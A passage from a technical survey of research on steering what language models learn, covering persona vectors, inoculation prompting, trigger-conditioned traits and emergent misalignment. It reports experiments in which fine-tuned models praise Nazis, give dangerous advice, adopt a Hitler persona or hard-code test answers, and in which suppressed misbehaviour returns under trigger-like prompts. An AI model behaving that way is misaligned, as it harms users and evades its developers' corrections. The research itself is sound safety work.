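The fifth row shows where the improvement came from. In the successful version, the researchers also copied activations from one place to another, for instance from a 1 at the bottom left to the top right, which gave the network practice with the missing combinations, labelled by the algorithm. When they copied activations only to the same place, the network failed again. Moving the digits in the images themselves worked nearly as well. So the method helped the network learn the right rule here mainly by supplying the missing cases, much as adding examples on which two rules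 give different answers would.

A language task gives better evidence that interchange intervention training affects the mechanism. A BERT model had to decide how two sentences were related, and the intended algorithm first worked out how their verb phrases were related. Training on extra examples built from recombined phrases produced perfect accuracy, but the resulting model mostly failed the swap test, which checks whether the model computes this intermediate step in the intended place. Interchange intervention training reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and the swap test.

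The method depends on choosing the right activations. In BERT, the results were nearly perfect only when the chosen activations were in layer 6 or later, while in the image network they had to be in an early layer, directly above the part of the image they represented. The method also needs an algorithm that gives the right answer after every swap. On a third task, following commands in a grid world, even the best combination of methods handled new directions of movement only 15% of the time.

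The *pyvene* library (2024) for intervening on networks includes the training method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version in which the source differs from the base only in variables that should not matter, so the network learns to ignore them. Other researchers want networks with a known mechanism as test cases. Sun and Toneva used a related technique to produce the 600 networks for their comparison of mechanisms. It varies a hand-built network's weights and design but constrains it to keep the same algorithm.

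### Supplying a trait so that the weights need not learn it

For traits that are hard to write down as an algorithm, such as flattery or dishonesty, researchers use persona vectors, which are steering vectors for aspects of a language model's character. They compute them in the usual way, from answers in which a prompted model shows the trait and answers in which it shows the opposite.

Subtracting such a vector while a model runs can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that contain the trait, then stops adding it after training. Suppose matching the training answers requires 1 unit of the trait, with the weights supplying t and the vector supplying c. Gradient descent pushes t + c toward 1, so t stops at 1 − c. With c = 0.75, the model keeps only 0.25 of the trait when the steering ends. The developer has to know which trait to expect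 and choose a layer and a strength.

Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three language models at thirteen strengths from 0 to 3. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. At full strength, hallucination was still at 70% or more in every model, while sycophancy fell further.

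Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi had recommended the method because it preserved general knowledge. The audit confirmed this, since scores on a standard knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths. But steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which it wasn't supposed to affect. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in HarmBench, a collection of such requests.

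| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strength 3 | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer by this measure. Most of the change came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated over 96% of the time, so the vector affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. The smaller Qwen model still complied with 25% to 30% of unsafe requests on a different test. The sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and their direction varied between tests. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance on that other test rose from 42% to 59%, although its HarmBench rate stayed the same.

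Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, as the high rates without steering indicate, and that the vector partly counteracted the weakening. They ran each setting only once and didn't compare the persona vectors with random vectors of the same size, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on the trait's direction or whether any large enough disturbance during training would produce it.

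### Traits that are older than fine-tuning

Fine-tuning probably doesn't create these traits from nothing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four persona vectors in versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. They could extract working vectors from a version saved 0.22% of the way through. The vectors may exist even earlier, but the method only works on a model that already writes coherent text.

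The traits appeared at different times. The vector for "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people, had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely developed by the end. The earliest vectors could steer the finished assistant model, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3.

Post-training had made the assistant less likely to show some of these traits, but a direction from early pretraining could still bring them out. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing mechanisms. Preventative steering may therefore stop fine-tuning from making a model more sycophantic, but the model already had a direction for sycophancy before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered models only during text generation, so they didn't test whether early vectors would also work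 preventatively.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

A developer can also use prompts to supply the trait during training. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged. After training, the developer returns to normal prompts. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it under the same name in October 2025.

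Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model afterwards wrote Spanish with normal capitalization. The model learned different rules from the same answers, depending on one sentence in the prompt. The separation wasn't perfect, since asking for Spanish also somewhat weakened the learning of capitals.

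They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broader bad behaviour, but the model still learned to write insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other kinds of flawed data. One contained a deliberately planted spurious cue, like those used in image research. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. The test reversed this relationship. A model relied on the cue less in the test if its training prompt included the statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings. The best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy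 lost because of the cue.

The method also reduced hard-coded answers to programming tests, false agreement with users, and insults. It usually did little damage to the skill the data were meant to teach, though most of the prompts that reduced false agreement also slightly lowered accuracy on the mathematics task. Small changes in wording mattered a good deal; for example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

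### Less pressure to change

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. Suppose a model normally gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001, so the loss, −log p, is 6.9. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish and this raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1. The gradient on the answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls from nearly 1 to 0.1. The prompt has no instruction about capitals, so training still pushes the model to write in them.

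Their experiments partly support this. Prompts that described the trait worked, while a very similar prompt that left it out didn't. In another test, they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" was less effective than asking for capitals. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases.

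The fifth case is hard to explain this way. None of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 hard-code its answers before training, so they can't have made those answers much less surprising at the start. They still worked as inoculations. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning and the pressure fell after that, but nobody has tested this.

The method can also be seen as deliberately planting a spurious cue. The request appears in every training example, so it predicts the unwanted trait perfectly. If the model comes to depend on the request, the trait should disappear when the request is absent. But the trait should also return whenever something resembles the request, which is the method's main weakness.

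### Traits that stay tied to a trigger

Tan and colleagues could bring the trait back with a short system prompt about the code the model writes, even though they hadn't used that prompt in training. Wichers and colleagues found that their inoculated review model relied on ambiance more than a normally trained one when a prompt told it to. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour.

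In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models were trained on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an unusual formatting instruction. When that instruction was present, the trained models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of cases. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten models when they were tested without a system prompt. When the training prompt was restored, they gave his name nearly every time.

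Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. The models evidently responded more to the prompt's words or form than to its meaning. The results varied a lot between models, and in models trained with another inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt had this effect.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When tested with the training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if another model had written the false answers and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on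 its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Giving the trigger a meaning in advance

If ordinary words make leaky triggers, a made-up word might be safer. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary as the name of a quarantine mode. The token meant nothing to the model at first, so they trained the base model, which has 120 billion weights, on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining the token. In the documents, AI systems give harmful answers in quarantine mode and behave well otherwise. This stage, between pretraining and post-training, is called midtraining.

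The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. The table gives rates of misaligned answers. None of the test prompts contained the new token.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other kinds of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
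| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Midtraining more than halved both rates under an ordinary prompt, and the model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But putting the plain English word "quarantine" in the prompt was enough to bring risky advice back to the level of the model without midtraining. These prompts had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so the fine-tuning had created the connection between them and risky advice.

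Ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better than the new method and did about equally well on the other tests. The new method was also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with more. The same recipe wasn't consistently effective in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

Its most encouraging result came from reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice. With documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour, misalignment under an ordinary prompt stayed low in every training run, whereas inoculation prompting failed to keep it low in at least one. However, when the training also rewarded following formatting instructions, those instructions themselves came to trigger misalignment.

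### Has the mechanism changed, or only its conditions?

One way to compare these methods is by the effort needed to bring a behaviour back. An inoculated model may need only a few words in its prompt and no further training, so it must still contain the mechanism for the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation changed which inputs the mechanism acts on. The model whose biology region was deleted needed 92 million tokens of retraining, as many as a model that had never trained on biology or related subjects, so the deletion had removed the mechanism. Gradient routing had only determined where the mechanism would form, and it was intact until the deletion.

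Tan and colleagues see a possible link between the two methods, since one confines a trait to a context and the other confines it to a region of the network. In practice, a developer can delete the region before releasing the model, but can't prevent users from writing prompts that resemble the training context.

The evidence doesn't settle whether preventative steering selects the mechanism. Tang and colleagues measured outputs under standard tests and did not try to recover the trait with special prompts or retraining. Persona vectors form early in pretraining, so if a model is less sycophantic after preventative steering, it probably still has the direction for sycophancy but uses it less.

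Interchange intervention training is the only one of the four methods for which researchers directly compared the network's internal computation with an intended algorithm. They also chose the relevant activations before training. This avoids a problem that Méloux and colleagues found in trained networks, where a search can find many mappings that all pass the test. But the comparison covers only the steps that the algorithm specifies. The algorithm for the four digits, for instance, doesn't specify how the network should recognise a digit, so a network could pass every swap test while recognising digits by a spurious cue.

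## Why does training return to some solutions and not others?

Training tends to return to a solution when moving toward it still lowers the loss. In the best-studied case, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful medical advice also makes a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can confine the harm to medicine with a penalty, but the wider misbehaviour comes back when they remove the penalty and continue training.

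### A narrow rule and a general rule for the same data

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

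A training set of harmful medical answers fits at least two rules. The narrow rule is to give harmful answers only to medical questions, and the general rule is to give harmful answers to everything. Both produce the same answers to medical questions, so the training data can't distinguish them, just as no ordinary training string separated Equal-Count from Nested. Most people would expect a model to learn the narrow rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that models would learn the general one.

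In experiments first described in 2025, researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer model on 6,000 bad medical answers. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to limit its bad behavior to medicine. It still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With one bad answer to every twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

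A penalty worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance. Training then minimised

loss on the bad medical answers + β · KL divergence on the other subjects.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

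Some models trained with weaker penalties seemed to follow the narrow rule, but became generally misaligned when the team scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. The tendency was present but hidden, like the wrapped skills in earlier fine-tuning experiments. The team therefore based its comparisons on models trained with stronger penalties, which did not become generally misaligned when scaled in this way.

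### Efficiency and stability

The team compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all at layer 24: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small matrices to them. Its rank limits how many independent directions it can change.

A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss at the same parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The team multiplied each trained solution's weights by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm than the general solution to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

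Stability is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. The team replaced each steering vector or adapter table x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ also has the same length, because (1 − ε²) + ε² = 1. The test therefore changes the direction of the solution but not its size. With ε = 0.6, for instance, x shrinks to 80% of its length and the noise makes up the difference. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three forms.

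Finally, when the team removed the penalty from narrow solutions and continued training on the medical data, both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. Conversely, adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow.

### Why efficiency alone would not cause a return

The general solution was more efficient and more stable, but it also had a lower training loss, so the solutions were not equally good. A model with two weights shows why this difference matters.

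Suppose the harmfulness of a medical answer is 2g + n, where the weight g is a general tendency to do harm and n affects only medical questions. The training target is 1, so the loss is (2g + n − 1)². The general tendency is more efficient because g = 0.5 is enough by itself, whereas n would have to reach 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises g twice as fast as n and stops at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, where the general tendency accounts for 80% of the harm.

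A strong penalty on harm in other subjects forces g to 0 and n to 1. The loss on the medical data is then zero and has no gradient, so removing the penalty leaves the weights unchanged, even though a more efficient solution exists.

Now suppose n fails to act on 2% of medical questions. At g = 0 and n = 1, the loss is 0.02. Only g = 0.5 and n = 0 gives zero loss, and gradient descent will slowly move the weights there once the penalty is gone. Efficiency can therefore explain which solution training finds from scratch, but training returns to a solution only if its loss is lower than the current one's or if something else, such as weight decay or noise, moves the weights back.

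### An expensive condition

The narrow solution may have a higher loss because it needs a condition, "if the question is medical", and mistakes in applying that condition raise the loss a lot. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so one confident mistake can outweigh many small advantages. The table gives made-up values of p for the word that turns an answer harmful.

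| Model | Condition works (98% of questions) | Condition fails (2%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | p = 0.6, loss 0.51 | p = 0.001, loss 6.91 | 0.64 |
| General | p = 0.55, loss 0.60 | p = 0.55, loss 0.60 | 0.60 |

The narrow model does better than the general model on 98% of the questions but has a higher average loss. This could explain why the real narrow model fitted the training data less well, even though it gave bad medical advice at least as often as the general one.

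It is not obvious, though, why the condition would fail. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a condition that was too easily met would not raise the training loss. A model with such a condition might give bad advice about vitamins or exercise, but it wouldn't talk about ruling the world. The narrow steering vector is also hard to reconcile with a newly learned filter, because it adds the same numbers whatever the question. Later layers must therefore already respond differently in medical contexts. Comparing the losses example by example would test the explanation directly, since it predicts that a few very large losses account for the difference.

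Models can learn to limit a behaviour to certain conditions when doing so fits the training data better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% with fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time in response to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes had restricted when the model misbehaved, but its misbehaviour still went well beyond poisoning food.

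Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had more success with mixed data than Soligo and colleagues. They added ordinary conversations equal to 5% of the harmful data, either at random or by choosing those with the highest values of

(loss under misaligned models − loss under an aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + a small constant).

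A high score means that a generally misaligned model predicts the harmless answer badly. High-scoring examples raise the loss of the general rule, much as separating strings raise the loss of Equal-Count. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter model after training on bad medical advice.

| Training method | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
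| No defence | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| KL penalty on the medical data | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Random conversations added | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| Selected conversations added, without refusals | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The KL penalty did worse here than in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, probably because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the medical data, where it opposed the change they were trying to teach. With selected conversations, the model learned the narrow task as well as before, so a model can follow a condition without giving harmful medical answers less often. It is unclear why even random conversations worked fairly well when good advice on other subjects had failed for Soligo and colleagues, though the two teams used different models and different harmless data.

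Some of the apparent narrowness may also come from the choice of test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions might have missed a similar dependence on medical cues.

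### Concepts from pretraining

Another explanation is that the model already has a concept of a harmful character from pretraining, and strengthening that concept is easier than building a new medical habit. Wang and colleagues looked for such concepts in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect usually responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

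On this account, the character lowers the loss by making the harmful training answers more likely, but it also brings along the rest of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in reinforcement learning, where rewarding bad advice also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model far less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written answers do. Soligo and colleagues also report in their abstract that general misalignment is more influential than the narrow kind in the pretraining distribution.

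A simpler version of this idea is that fine-tuning just undoes the assistant's training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that fine-tuning in the opposite direction quickly returned models to their pretraining distribution. But this can't be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared harmlessness scores question by question before any assistant training and after harmful fine-tuning, and found an average correlation of only about 0.3.

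Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) tried to trace the harmful characters to their source. They identified features in four open models that could induce misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

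Broad misalignment may depend on the question-and-answer form of the training data. Zhang and colleagues induced it with human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, and the most downvoted answers had a stronger effect. Pretraining text about villains may teach the model what a villain is without teaching the assistant to act like one.

The concept also doesn't seem to be fully settled by pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The model also switched back and forth on a simpler test, in which the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, and it could either work out the next sum or continue the pattern with 4. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion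 tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its pretraining loss appeared stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent data determine which ones win, so even the starting point for fine-tuning can vary.

If the general solution depends on a few concepts, blocking them should keep fine-tuning narrow. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and added a penalty during fine-tuning for moving them in the misaligned direction. After one pass through a set of bad financial advice, a strong penalty reduced general misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even though the penalty still applied.

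The evidence suggests that the misalignment returned through other features in the same layer. Freezing all the later layers didn't prevent its return, but replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's removed it. A new search also found more features in that layer that could cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty blocked particular ways of learning the general rule, whereas Soligo and colleagues penalised the rule's effects on the answers, however the model had learned it.

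### Overlapping features

General misalignment could also be a side effect of how networks store features. A network represents more features than it has independent directions, so the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that, because of this overlap, strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful features close to it.

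Let u and v be unit vectors for a target feature and a harmful feature, with cosine similarity s. Adding a·u to the activations raises their component along v by a·s. If s is 0.3, strengthening the target feature by 10 also strengthens the harmful one by 3.

Minegishi and colleagues found that data that cause emergent misalignment have features closer to harmful features than other data do. Removing the training examples closest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing examples at random. This is good evidence that closeness to harmful features predicts which data are risky, but most of the misalignment remained.

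Overlap would also make a narrow solution less efficient. To strengthen u without affecting v, the change has to be at right angles to v, which makes it 1/√(1 − s²) times as long. This factor is 1.05 for s = 0.3 and 1.67 for s = 0.8. In this simple picture, however, the longer change eventually reaches the same loss. Soligo and colleagues' narrow solutions had a higher loss even at their best size, so this kind of overlap doesn't fully explain their results.

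These explanations are compatible, since a harmful character from pretraining could also lie close to the features for bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, says that the reason narrow data generalise so broadly is still contested.

### Does a lower training loss mean more misalignment?

If the general rule fits the harmful data better, models with lower training loss should be more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. Across these runs, training loss correlated with alignment scores at 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and at 0.51 on 200 everyday questions, so models that fitted the data better tended to be less aligned.

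They also looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 16 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 points on the 320 questions. The 16-point gap was therefore probably noise, and none of the schedules seems to have found a narrow solution.

The correlation alone is weak evidence for the general rule, because a run that has learned less from harmful data would have a higher loss and do less harm anyway. The failed search is more informative, though it wasn't very broad because runs with the same peak learning rate often had similar loss curves. Its failure fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that a narrow solution exists but nothing in ordinary training keeps the model there.

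*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that whether a model learns its task before becoming misaligned depends on the training data. When 12 open models were fine-tuned on insecure code, only two became generally misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping early could preserve most of the skill without the misalignment. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training progress. Stopping early never prevented this while preserving at least 90% of what the models learned of the task.

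The code results resemble reversion, since the models first behaved narrowly and became generally misaligned as training went on. Testing a model's skill at that earlier point would not have shown that it would later become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medicine is different because bad advice to patients is close to the harms that their alignment questions measure. Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment with both kinds of data.

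When a misaligned model quickly returns to good behaviour under further training, the cause may be a superficial feature of the data instead of a solution that training favours. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered almost at once, but traced this largely to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, training could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

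### What the measures can predict about other rules

Researchers can use efficiency and stability to compare solutions they have already found. Soligo and colleagues had to know which wider behaviour to penalise to obtain the narrow solution. They could not have used these measures to detect a general rule that nobody had thought to test.

They are most useful for predicting what happens when a constraint ends. A constrained solution will probably not last if its training loss is higher than that of a nearby alternative. The prediction is much less certain when the losses are equal, as they can be for Equal-Count and Nested. One could train a network to follow Nested using separating strings, then remove those strings and continue training. If both rules fitted the remaining data perfectly, the loss would not push the network back to Equal-Count, even if that rule were more efficient. Weight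 decay or noise might still move the network away from Nested.

The noise test also measures something different from the local learning coefficient. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the coefficient, so a solution in a steeper valley can do worse on the noise test without having a higher coefficient.

Efficiency also depends on the starting model, because the norm measures distance from that model's weights. In the example with g and n, the general tendency was more efficient only because each unit of g had twice the effect of a unit of n. Different pretraining could reverse that advantage. Wen and colleagues found that the same insecure code had opposite effects on versions of one model, which is a reason to repeat the measurements for each new starting model.
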